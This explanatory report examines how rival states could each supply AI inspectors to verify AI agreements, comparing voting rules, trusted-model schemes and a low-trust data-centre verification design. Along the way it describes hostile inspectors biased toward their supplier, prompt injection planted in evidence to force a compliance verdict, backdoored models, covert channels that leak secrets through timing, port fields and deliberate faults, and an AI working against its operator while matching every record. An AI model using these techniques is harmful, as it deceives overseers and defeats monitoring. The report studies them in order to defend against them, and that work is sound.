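# AI inspectors supplied by each rival party, and the rules for combining their findings

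## What it means for each rival to supply its own AI inspector

A joint AI inspection is one possible way to verify that rivals are following an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence. Each rival supplies its own AI model, the models examine the same confidential evidence, and the system reports a violation only when enough of them agree that it happened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Arms control agreements have contained such mechanisms since at least 1959, and researchers now study how similar ones could work for limits on AI.

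These limits vary widely. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and the more dangerous lines of AI research. Scher and Thiergart examine narrower goals: locating a country's AI chips, confirming that a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses. They assume that any cheater would be a state with ample money and skill.

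### Secrets on one side, suspicion on the other

Anyone checking claims of this kind has to examine material such as chip records, training logs, source code, or perhaps the model itself, which developers most want to keep from competitors. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and that China called the accusation groundless. An American laboratory that believes the accusation will probably not let Chinese officials read its training code, and Chinese laboratories have their own reasons to keep American officials out.

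Cryptography can partly solve this problem. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, in a form that lets the other confirm that the right code ran on the right data. This works well for questions that a programmer can specify exactly, such as whether the chip-hours in a ledger exceed a fixed limit. It works badly for questions that require reading and judgement, such as whether a series of small experiments amounts to a forbidden research programme, or whether a log fits the purpose that the laboratory declared for it. An AI model could in principle do this reading, and its operators could then erase it, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw.

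The remaining choice is which model to use, and the US and China have a long record of suspicion about each other's models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall models from the American company Anthropic, citing security flaws that would allow US surveillance. The US Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from government systems, and the State Department has instructed embassies to publicise the dangers of using them. These measures also serve commercial and industrial ends, so they are imperfect evidence of what either government believes about the other's technology. Still, neither government is likely to let the other's model alone determine whether it has broken a treaty.

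### The vocabulary, and a case with two parties

Here, an *inspector* is an AI model that examines evidence of a party's conduct and judges whether that party broke an agreed rule. The *inspected party* is the one whose conduct the inspector examines (technical papers often call it the prover), and the *accusing party* is the rival that would gain from a finding against the inspected party. An inspector raises a *flag* when it concludes that a violation occurred.

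The *agreement rule* sets the minimum number *k* of the *n* inspectors that must raise a flag for the system to report a violation. An *any-flag rule* requires only one flag (*k* = 1), a *majority rule* requires flags from more than half of the inspectors, and a *unanimity rule* requires flags from all of them (*k* = *n*).

Suppose countries A and B have agreed to cap the size of training runs, and B suspects that one of A's data centres exceeded the cap in March. Each country supplies one inspector, and both inspectors read the same logs. B's inspector flags a violation, but A's does not. The correct report depends on whether A exceeded the cap, but the system has only the two conflicting findings as evidence.

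| What A did | Flags | Any-flag rule (*k* = 1) | Unanimity rule (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the cap | 1 of 2 | Reports the violation, correctly | Reports nothing, wrongly |
| Kept to the cap | 1 of 2 | Reports a violation, wrongly | Reports nothing, correctly |

Unanimity can produce a *veto*, in which one inspector blocks the report of a true violation by not flagging it. The any-flag rule can produce a *false accusation*, a report of a violation that did not occur. With two inspectors, majority rule is the same as unanimity, because more than half of two is two. No choice of *k* prevents both errors. Majority rule becomes a separate option only with at least three inspectors. The obvious third is a *neutral inspector*, one with no interest in the outcome, which a third party would usually supply.

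The inspectors in the example may disagree because one of them misread the logs. But either could also be a *hostile inspector*, one that votes in its supplier's interest regardless of the evidence. If both are hostile, A's never flags and B's always does, so every inspection turns out as the table shows. The any-flag rule would then convict A every time and the unanimity rule would clear it every time, whatever the logs contained.

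A party's preference between the rules reveals little about its intentions. A country that plans to cheat will want unanimity because its own inspector can then block any finding, but so will an honest country that expects its rival to fabricate charges. Each country is sometimes the inspected party and sometimes the accuser, so any rule it demands for its own protection also applies when it accuses its rival.

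### One model that both trust, or one model each

The simplest alternative is a single inspector that both sides accept. Scher and Thiergart mention "a mutually trusted AI system" that would evaluate another country's models. It could confirm complex properties in zero knowledge, so the other side would learn the answer but none of the sensitive information behind it. They say this approach requires favourable developments in AI technology, and they group it with mechanisms that, in the vast majority of cases, need years of research before anyone could use them. They also discuss a hardware counterpart, a mutually trusted data centre where a verifier could re-run part of a rival's declared computing work, though they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

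*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes in more detail what it would take for a model to stand in for a trusted third party. It begins with an old cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn which of them is richer without disclosing their fortunes. In the paper's scheme, the two agree on a model, the exact prompt, the permitted inputs (two whole numbers of a fixed size) and the permitted outputs (the word "first" or "second"). They submit their figures to a closed environment, where the model compares them, and only the one-word answer leaves that environment.

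More generally, *n* parties hold private data *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and want the value *y* = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) of some function *F* on which they have agreed. The result has to be correct, and no party may learn anything about another honest party's data. Shumailov and colleagues set conditions for this:

- The model must be stateless, so that it retains nothing from one use to the next.
- The system must control the flow of information explicitly, and the users must be able to confirm that the right model, prompt and constraints are in force.
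- The model must be trustworthy and able to do the task.

In an inspection, the private data would be one party's logs, *F* would be the question of whether those logs show a breach, and the permitted outputs could be limited to "violation" and "no violation".

This approach is much weaker than cryptography, as its authors acknowledge. A cryptographic protocol has a proof based on a hard mathematical problem. Here the guarantees are heuristic, and to some extent they have to be, because human language is too imprecise for every question to be translated into a mathematical function. A treaty clause on "dangerous research", for example, would be hard to translate. The hardware also falls short. In 2025 the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to keep data in memory confidential or to guarantee statelessness, so operators would have to isolate the machines physically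 and switch them off and on between uses.

In practice, outsiders can confirm which model is running only if its owner publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But anyone who has the weights can search for inputs that fool the model. In a treaty inspection, the inspected party prepares the evidence, and it would have the motive and the time to run that search. Shumailov and colleagues also assume that somebody has already vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. This may be a reasonable assumption for two companies that share a supplier, but Washington and Beijing would face the original problem again, since each would want to know who built the model and who vetted it.

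Party-supplied inspectors avoid that negotiation. Neither A nor B has to trust the other's model, because each has its own on the panel. Both must still trust that the evidence is genuine, that every inspector is asked the same question, and that the evaluation environment (the sealed computers from which only an agreed result may leave) is secure. The last requirement is stricter than before, because the inspected party is now letting a rival's program, possibly one whose workings it cannot examine, run on a machine that holds its secrets.

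| Arrangement | What both sides must accept about the inspector | If that confidence is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually trusted AI system (Scher and Thiergart) | One model's competence and impartiality | Whoever controls the model controls every verdict |
| Model as trusted third party in a constrained environment (Shumailov and colleagues) | One model, its prompt, its limits on input and output, and its prior vetting | Private data may leak, or the one verdict may be wrong |
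| One inspector per party | Nothing about the rival's model, but a shared agreement rule | A hostile inspector can block or fabricate findings, as far as the rule allows |

The first two rows of the table are similar, and one can read the work of Shumailov and colleagues as a specification for the kind of system that Scher and Thiergart only name. The main difference is between these two and the panel. Parties that use a single model argue about that model, while parties that use a panel argue about *k* and also need some assurance that the inspectors will not all make the same mistake on the same evidence, because a second inspector adds little if it repeats the first one's errors.

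### How rivals have inspected each other before

In bilateral arms control, each side usually sends its own inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements for *Who Watches?*, a short research-sprint study published by Uppsala University. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 were party-on-party, meaning that one signatory checked the other directly. In multilateral agreements, 53% of the mechanisms were party-on-party, 26% relied on a body set up by the treaty, and 21% used an existing outside body.

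The mechanisms date from 1959 to 2015 and used human inspectors, so the figures don't measure how well an AI inspector would perform. They do show that when two rivals make an agreement, they have almost always preferred to do their own inspections rather than rely on a third party, which makes the single trusted model look like the less familiar choice. However, institutional bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications (inspections that follow a specific suspicion of cheating), although they accounted for only 21% of all mechanisms. A panel of AI inspectors would matter most when a violation is suspected, and in those cases neutral institutions have usually done the inspecting. But thirteen cases is a small number, and challenge inspections cluster in multilateral treaties, so the pattern may reflect the kind of treaty more than a preference about who should judge.

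The analogy has another limit. In a party-on-party inspection, as the term is generally understood, one party sends inspectors to the party it doubts, and those inspectors report to their own government. There is no vote, and the inspected side's experts have no formal way to stop the other side from drawing its conclusions. In a joint inspection, both parties' inspectors sit together and produce a common verdict. That verdict could carry more weight with outsiders than one government's complaint, but the inspected party gets a vote on its own case.

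### The state of US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China, the countries most often named as parties to such an agreement, have only begun to talk. Shortly before their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the prospect of checking Chinese commitments on AI, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024, when they judged that verifying many agreements was probably feasible, even at short notice, given substantial political will and physical access to data centres. The disagreement arises partly because Sacks, as an adviser, could not assume that political will.

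The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. It did produce a plan for a channel through which the two governments could tell each other about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported a November deadline for the dialogue's next meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later gave the date as 27 November.

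An incident channel is a long way from verification because it carries only what a government chooses to send. The governments may not have much to send. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic reporting systems and then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

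In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, and neither side published rules or a means of monitoring them, the Czech outlet Centrum.cz reported in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article asked whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would count as human involvement, or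 whether a person would have to confirm each strike. Until the governments settle that question, neither human nor AI inspectors could determine what counts as a violation.

Research has moved further than diplomacy. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation in AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers how the two countries could turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that can be checked, and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. According to the paper, the mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research and testing. Going by the labels alone, a joint AI inspection would belong mainly with oversight, though it would also need proof that the evidence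 is genuine and computers that both sides trust.

None of the official statements described here proposes that each side supply an AI inspector. Public reporting up to late November 2026 contains no sign of such a proposal from either government, but one could have been made in private talks or in documents that drew no attention.

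## How a joint inspection runs, from stored evidence to released verdict

The most detailed published design for an inspection between rivals is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It describes how one state could check what another does in its AI data centres even though neither trusts the other's chips or software. Cankaya released it as a draft so that engineers and arms control specialists could point out its mistakes, and nobody has built the system.

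The design assumes that each side is a government working with all of its domestic companies, and that either side may cheat but wants to hide it. A rival needs to catch a cheating state only once. Cankaya borrows a condition from cryptography, under which cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. An inspection can therefore deter cheating by checking only a sample of the evidence.

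Suppose again that country A is the inspected party and country B the accusing party. A owns the data centre, and B wants to know whether the work done there complies with the agreement.

### Recording the evidence before anyone asks for it

If A could prepare its records after learning what B suspected, it could tidy them first. The design prevents this with network taps, devices on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world that copy whatever passes. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records for regulators and police. Cankaya follows one request to an AI model through the system:

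1. The request and the model's answer cross the tapped cable, mixed with all the other traffic.
2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the original.
3. Only the hashes leave the building. A and B each store a copy and note when it arrived.
4. A recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
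5. A keeps the original data, or a means of reproducing it, and writes a manifest, which is an index of what each stretch of hashes contains.

The stored hashes act as a *commitment*. If A rewrites its March data in May, the new version won't match the hashes that B has held since March. B doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the inspection will test it against the data.

### Checking a rival's device without a shared chip

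The tap creates its own problem, because B relies on a device that sits in A's building and reads A's traffic. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but Cankaya advises the field to stop pursuing one. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding circuitry, and that even an electron microscope would struggle to reveal the sabotage.

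*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway in which each side uses its own devices and watches what the other's devices send. The gateway depends on optical splitters, pieces of glass fibre that divide the light from one cable between two. A splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it.

B's processor computes the hashes and sends them out, and a splitter gives A a copy to check. The processor could still hide a message in the timing of the signal or in the properties of the light, so the hashes then pass through a device that A controls, which retransmits them with new timing. A's device could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to B's processor, which compares it with the hashes it sent. With these checks, neither side has to trust the other's device.

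The gateway handles random numbers in a similar way. Some fields in network traffic, such as port numbers, can be filled freely by the sender, so A could use them to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. For example, port 5000 might mean 0 and port 5001 might mean 1. The gateway overwrites these fields with random values, but whoever chose those values could also hide information in them, so the two sides generate them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own. The gateway then combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If A committed to 0110 and B to 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can control the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

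Hashes of very short messages are a weak point. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token, B could hash the whole vocabulary and look up A's text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They propose making each hash cover more data, for example 100 network frames.

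Storage is a smaller obstacle. On deliberately wasteful assumptions, a centre with 100,000 AI chips would produce about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The hard drives to hold it would cost roughly €22.5 million, under 1% of the data centre's cost by the paper's estimate.

The splitters, hashing hardware and traffic-cleaning devices all exist separately, but no one has built or tested the complete gateway. It protects only the cables it is installed on. A could try to send results out by radio or through the power lines, so the scheme also needs physical monitoring of the whole site. The gateway records what passed through it but does not check whether the agreement allowed it.

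### How many records B has to check

B picks hashes at random and challenges A to produce the data behind them. If A misreported a fraction *p* of its records, each random check has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on an honest one. The probability that *m* checks find at least one misreported record is therefore

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

In Cankaya and colleagues' example, 3,200 challenges detect a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence. The formula does not include the data centre's size, so B needs no more challenges for a large site than for a small one. Higher misreporting rates take far fewer challenges to detect. At a rate of 1%, 300 challenges give about a 95% chance of detection.

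But even 0.1% of requests can be a large number. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the version of the design that Cankaya posted online for comment, assumes that a fleet of 200,000 AI chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million a day. Sampling works much better for violations that need a lot of computing, such as a secret training run, than for a violation that consists of a few dangerous answers.

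The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a misreported record when they check one. If they notice only half of the misreported records they check, the effective rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the same 3,200 challenges have about an 80% chance of succeeding.

### Inside the evaluation environment

A's data goes into an evaluation environment inside A's own data centre, so that not even an encrypted copy has to leave the site. Cankaya recommends at least three small computer clusters there, each from a different supply chain and with different hardware and software. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All of them receive the same input, and the whole installation might fill only three server racks. The inspection then runs as follows:

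1. B sends its challenge through a one-way optical link. The receiving end has no laser, so it cannot send anything back.
2. A supplies the original data, the relevant manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each cluster reassembles the data and checks it against the hashes and the manifest.
4. Each cluster re-runs the computation and compares the outcome with A's record.
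5. Each cluster screens the work for compliance. It checks whether the work was training or ordinary use, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the output served a banned purpose.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts.
7. If they agree, the result leaves through a channel that both sides can watch, built like the one in the gateway.

The released result is very short. When the clusters find no problem, it can be just the challenged hashes. When they find a violation, it can give the hashes of the suspicious data without including the data itself.

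Re-running an AI model takes powerful chips, which are too complex for either side to verify. Cankaya therefore puts a small, simple computer in charge of them. This computer gives the chips the inputs of the computation but withholds the output that A claimed, so a sabotaged chip has to do the calculation and can't just copy the claimed output and report a match.

Other proposals rely more on shared facilities. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests a secure, neutral data centre that both sides oversee. According to the Oxford report behind that article, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a scheme with such a centre and special verification hardware appeared possible within a few years, given serious effort.

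*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a prototype that Duddu and He built of the kind of single-model system Shumailov and colleagues proposed. The model runs inside a protected section of a processor, so every party has to trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, which would be hard for China to accept. Harack also warns against assuming that today's protected processors could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

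Duddu and He found with their prototype that a model can leak private material in its answers even when the hardware is secure, by repeating it word for word or paraphrasing it. Any AI inspector could have this problem. They trained their model to resist such leaks and added a monitor to rewrite suspicious answers. Cankaya's design leaves much less room for leaks because the inspectors' written reasoning never has to leave the environment.

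### The rule for releasing a verdict

Cankaya writes that "agreement is required before anything is released." If the clusters disagree, no verdict is released and the disagreement triggers an investigation. Read literally, this applies even when only one of three clusters dissents.

This is stricter than the unanimity rule described earlier, because every cluster must also agree before the system can report that A complied. With three inspectors, the rules give these results:

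| Inspectors that flag | Any-flag rule | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | Cankaya's release rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | No violation reported | No violation reported | No violation reported | Compliance confirmed |
| 1 of 3 | Violation reported | No violation reported | No violation reported | Nothing released, investigation opens |
| 2 of 3 | Violation reported | Violation reported | No violation reported | Nothing released, investigation opens |
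| 3 of 3 | Violation reported | Violation reported | Violation reported | Violation reported |

A's inspector can still veto a finding under Cankaya's rule, but B will know that the clusters disagreed, which has some value. B's inspector gains a matching power to stop A from ever receiving a clean result.

An inspection can also fail before the verdicts are compared. If A cannot produce the challenged data, or the data does not match its hash, A fails the challenge outright. If the data matches but the repeated computation gives a different output, the case goes to investigation, because the cause might be false technical details from A, work that was not what A claimed, or a malfunction.

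Cankaya does not specify who would investigate or what they could demand to see, calling this a partly political question outside the paper's scope, but insists that the parties agree beforehand on a procedure that ends by attributing the anomaly to error or malice. This is a large gap because every contested case leads to an investigation. A could accept the entire technical design and then refuse the investigators entry.

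### Calculations and judgements

How much a disagreement between the clusters proves depends on what they disagree about. Some of their work is calculation, such as computing a hash or re-running a model. A calculation has one correct answer, so a mismatch means that something malfunctioned or somebody supplied false information. Other engineers can repeat the calculation on fresh machines to find out which cluster was wrong.

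Getting AI computations to match exactly takes care, because computers round numbers as they go and the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips perform enormous numbers of such additions, and different chips and programs group them differently.

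Cankaya proposes that A record everything that affects the grouping: the type of chip, the exact model weights, how the work was divided between chips, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during use. With these details, B's cluster can reproduce A's arithmetic even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this in software for one small model, Qwen3 4B.

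If inspectors accepted near matches, A could hide information in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a tolerant check leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

One reader of the online draft objected that exact repetition would require every program, library and data pipeline to behave identically, and that any update could break it. Cankaya replied that identical results under fixed conditions are already normal when models answer requests. The reader accepted this but argued that training is harder, because each step depends on the ones before it and an inspector cannot re-check an isolated sample without heavy computation. Cankaya suggested starting with models in use and relying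 on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Direct evidence for an agreement to cap training runs, like the one between A and B, would therefore come later. Until then, B could check whether A's declared work accounts for all of its computing capacity, since a hidden training run would have to use some of it.

Two inspectors can read the same records correctly and still judge them differently. Suppose A's laboratory ran 400 short experiments on models that plan over long periods, and declared them as safety research. One inspector agrees that they were safety research, and another concludes that they formed a banned programme to make models more capable. Running the two inspectors again would probably produce the same split, and would not show which was right.

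Cankaya divides the work in much the same way, treating the check that a model is on an approved list as mechanical. The paper suggests AI "inspector agents" for tasks that take judgement, such as deciding whether to approve a new model or whether some output is evidence of a banned use. As an early example, it cites an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude, which reads measurements such as a machine's power use and temperature and judges whether the machine was training a model or running one. It also cites Agentic Witnessing, a protocol in which a language model reads private files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

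The paper does not prescribe which inspectors the clusters should run. If all three clusters run one jointly approved model, they should always reach the same verdict, and a mismatch would expose a tampered machine. But A and B would again have to trust a single model. If each cluster runs its owner's model, disagreements over judgement become a normal part of inspection. Cankaya assumes that a party can trust software only if it made the software domestically or can verify it mathematically. Nobody can yet verify a large language model that way, so this assumption points towards separate models.

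A could narrow a dispute over the judgement of B's inspector by having each cluster re-run the inspector on the same evidence, to confirm that the model B had registered produced the flag. That would rule out a last-minute substitution or a hardware fault, but it would not show whether B had trained the model to accuse A. B would also have to let its inspector run on A's machine.

### Readers' objections to the inspector agents

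Readers who commented on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raised their most serious doubts about the inspector agents. The argument for deterrence is that B needs to catch A only once, but one reader pointed out that this works only if a flag reliably means cheating. AI inspectors would probably raise many false alarms, and A could use these to persuade everyone to ignore the real ones.

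Another reader took this further, arguing that a cheater would not need to avoid the sample if it kept its violations similar to the cases that already cause false alarms and waited for B to get used to dismissing them. On this view, no political procedure for handling flags can make up for a high false alarm rate, because the rate is a technical property of the inspectors.

The sampling formula supports the objection because it also applies to false alarms. Suppose A is honest and an inspector wrongly flags one record in a thousand. In 3,200 checks it will raise about three false alarms on average, with a 96% chance of at least one. If three inspectors err at this rate on different records, the release rule would trigger nearly ten investigations per round, and investigations that frequent will soon become a formality.

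Cankaya also worries about this, because a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. The paper warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if B treated every anomaly as a deliberate violation. It calls for tests to identify typical false alarms before anyone deploys the system, and it lists the accuracy of inspector agents as an open research question. The critics and Cankaya mostly agree about the problem but disagree about how much of it a good procedure can fix.

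Inspector agents also have to read material that A supplied, and A could plant text in it that instructs them to report compliance (prompt injection). Weaknesses that all three inspectors share matter more than individual ones, because a trick that fools only one inspector leads to a split and an investigation, while one that fools all three produces a clean verdict.

Stored evidence gives B a partial answer, because B can challenge old records again with better inspectors as long as B has the hashes and A has the data. To be safe from discovery, A would have to fool both today's models and those that B might use in several years. Repeated challenges help only if the discovery comes in time to matter, and they could raise new false alarms about A's old work.

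One reader pointed out that the design does not cover an AI system working against A's wishes. Such a system could misuse permitted channels while its traffic matched every hash. The design treats A and B as groups of people who fear getting caught, but the threat of consequences for A might not influence the AI system at all.

### What a failed inspection can leak

B's cluster reads A's most valuable secrets during the inspection, and it can leak a little of that information through the release rule. B could program its cluster to give a wrong verdict whenever A's files contain a certain feature, such as a training method that B wants to know about. The verdicts would then disagree and nothing would be released, from which B would learn that A's files contain the feature.

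Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault can pass one bit to B in this way, a point that goes back to work by the cryptographers Yen and Joye. According to the paper, even a leak of fewer than ten bits could be serious, because the clusters handle model weights and customer data. The proposed remedy is a fault budget, in which A and B agree in advance on how many failures are normal and treat a higher number as suspicious.

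Even with a limit on faults, B can send information by choosing which inspections to spoil. If the clusters run 1,000 inspections and B's cluster makes exactly one fail, the position of the failure can convey about 10 bits, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. Three failures can convey about 27 bits. Cankaya and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the opposite problem, in which A signals to the outside world by faking hardware failures. They estimate that the point at which an answer breaks off can carry up to 13 bits, and that a large cluster with a normal failure rate could leak about 1,000 bits a day.

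A could reduce the leak by having the environment release results in batches. If 1,000 inspections produced a single combined result, B would learn only whether at least one had failed. But after a failure, honest investigators would have to search the whole batch for the cause.

The budget is harder to set when inspectors must make judgements. Repeated calculations should almost never disagree, so the parties can set a very low limit for calculation faults. But honest inspectors may often disagree about the purpose of a research project, and a limit high enough to allow for this also gives B room to send signals. Separate budgets for the two kinds of disagreement would at least let the parties keep the limit for calculation faults low.

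### Publishing each vote or only the result

Cankaya's system releases only the agreed result. The parties could instead publish how each inspector voted, and the paper does not weigh that option. The comparison depends partly on how much B's inspector could reveal through its vote. Suppose there are three inspectors, and those of A and the third party both find no violation:

| What leaves the environment | What B's inspector can signal | What the signal costs B |
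|---|---|---|
| All three votes | 1 bit per inspection | A dissent on the record, which could look honest |
| The combined result under an any-flag rule | 1 bit per inspection | A formal accusation each time it flags |
| The combined result under a majority or unanimity rule | Nothing | Its vote has no visible effect |
| Only an agreed result, as in Cankaya's design | 1 bit per inspection | A fault from the budget, and an investigation |

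Published votes give B the easiest channel for leaking information, at one bit per inspection. A 256-bit encryption key would take 256 inspections to leak, or more if B spaced out its signals to avoid notice. A hidden majority vote doesn't close the channel if A and B share no trusted machine to count the votes. Each cluster then has to do its own count, and the clusters must compare totals before anything leaves. B's cluster could report a false total to stop the release, which would again leak one bit.

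Publication could also help A to cheat. A knows what evidence it submitted, so it would learn from a record of individual votes which material each inspector tends to miss. Harack similarly argues that an inspected party that knows a test's detailed content can prepare work that passes the test but defies its purpose.

Publishing votes is useful because it creates a track record. If B's inspector flagged 40 of 100 inspections and the neutral inspector flagged none, A would have good reason to demand an examination of B's model. If the inspection releases only a blank result, A cannot tell which inspector caused the split, and a supplier faces no consequences for a model that always votes in its favor. Hiding votes does help the third party, because neither A nor B can easily punish it for a single unwelcome verdict.

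The parties could combine the two approaches by keeping individual votes inside the environment, where investigators could read them, and publishing only totals after a long series of inspections. The number of flags that B's inspector raised in 1,000 inspections can carry at most about 10 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the full list of its votes. The totals would expose an inspector that flags far more often than the others, but investigators would still have to examine the individual cases to find out whether its flags were justified.

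## How often honest inspectors miss violations or raise false alarms under each rule

Honest inspectors also make mistakes, and the agreement rule determines which of those mistakes affect the verdict. To calculate how often each rule gives a wrong verdict, suppose that country A, country B and a third party each supply an honest inspector, and that the three err independently, so when one misreads a case, the others are no more likely than usual to misread it. Both assumptions are optimistic, since a hostile inspector ignores the evidence and similar models may misread the same log.

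### The formula for *k* flags out of *n*

Let *d* be the probability that an inspector flags a true violation, and *f* the probability that it flags a compliant case. If all *n* inspectors have the same *d*, the probability that at least *k* of them flag a true violation is

P(report | violation) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *d*^*j* (1 − *d*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*.

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* inspectors out of *n*. Replacing *d* with *f* gives the probability of a false accusation. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) used this formula for surveillance sensors that send yes-or-no decisions to a central computer. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) used it for committees that accept or reject projects.

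If three inspectors each catch 90% of violations, wrongly flag 1% of compliant cases, and err independently, all three flag a true violation with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Exactly two flag it with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so majority rule catches 97.2% of violations. The same calculation with the 1% false alarm rate shows that majority rule wrongly flags about 0.03% of compliant cases.

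The table adds the other rules and applies them all to 10,000 cases, of which 10 are violations.

| Rule | Violations caught | Compliant cases wrongly reported | Violations found, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 | Reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector alone | 90% | 1% | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Any-flag (*k* = 1) | 99.9% | 2.97% | 9.99 | 297 | 3% |
| Majority (*k* = 2) | 97.2% | 0.03% | 9.7 | 3 | 77% |
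| Unanimity (*k* = 3) | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 7.3 | 0.01 | 99.9% |

Under the any-flag rule, the false alarm rate is 2.97%. Because there are 999 compliant cases for every violation, about 30 of every 31 reports against A would be false. In 10,000 cases, switching from majority rule to the any-flag rule catches an extra 0.27 violations and raises 294 more false alarms, or about 1,090 false alarms for each additional violation caught. Switching from unanimity to majority rule adds only roughly 1.2 false alarms for each additional violation caught.

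The any-flag rule's reports are much more reliable when violations are common. If half of the 10,000 cases were violations, 97% of its reports would be correct. So the rule could still make sense for inspections prompted by a specific and credible suspicion, even though it is unsuitable for routine screening.

Unanimity misses more than a quarter of violations, but B may get several chances to catch the same one. If a secret training run left three records, and the inspectors' errors were independent across records, the inspectors would unanimously report at least one with probability 1 − 0.271³, or 98%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because an inspector that fails to recognise a disguised training run in one record is likely to fail on the next too.

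### Why two inspectors are not enough

If only A and B supply inspectors, the any-flag rule catches 99% of violations and wrongly reports 1.99% of compliant cases. Unanimity catches 81% and wrongly reports 0.01%. Compared with a single inspector, the any-flag rule misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, while unanimity raises fewer false alarms but misses more violations.

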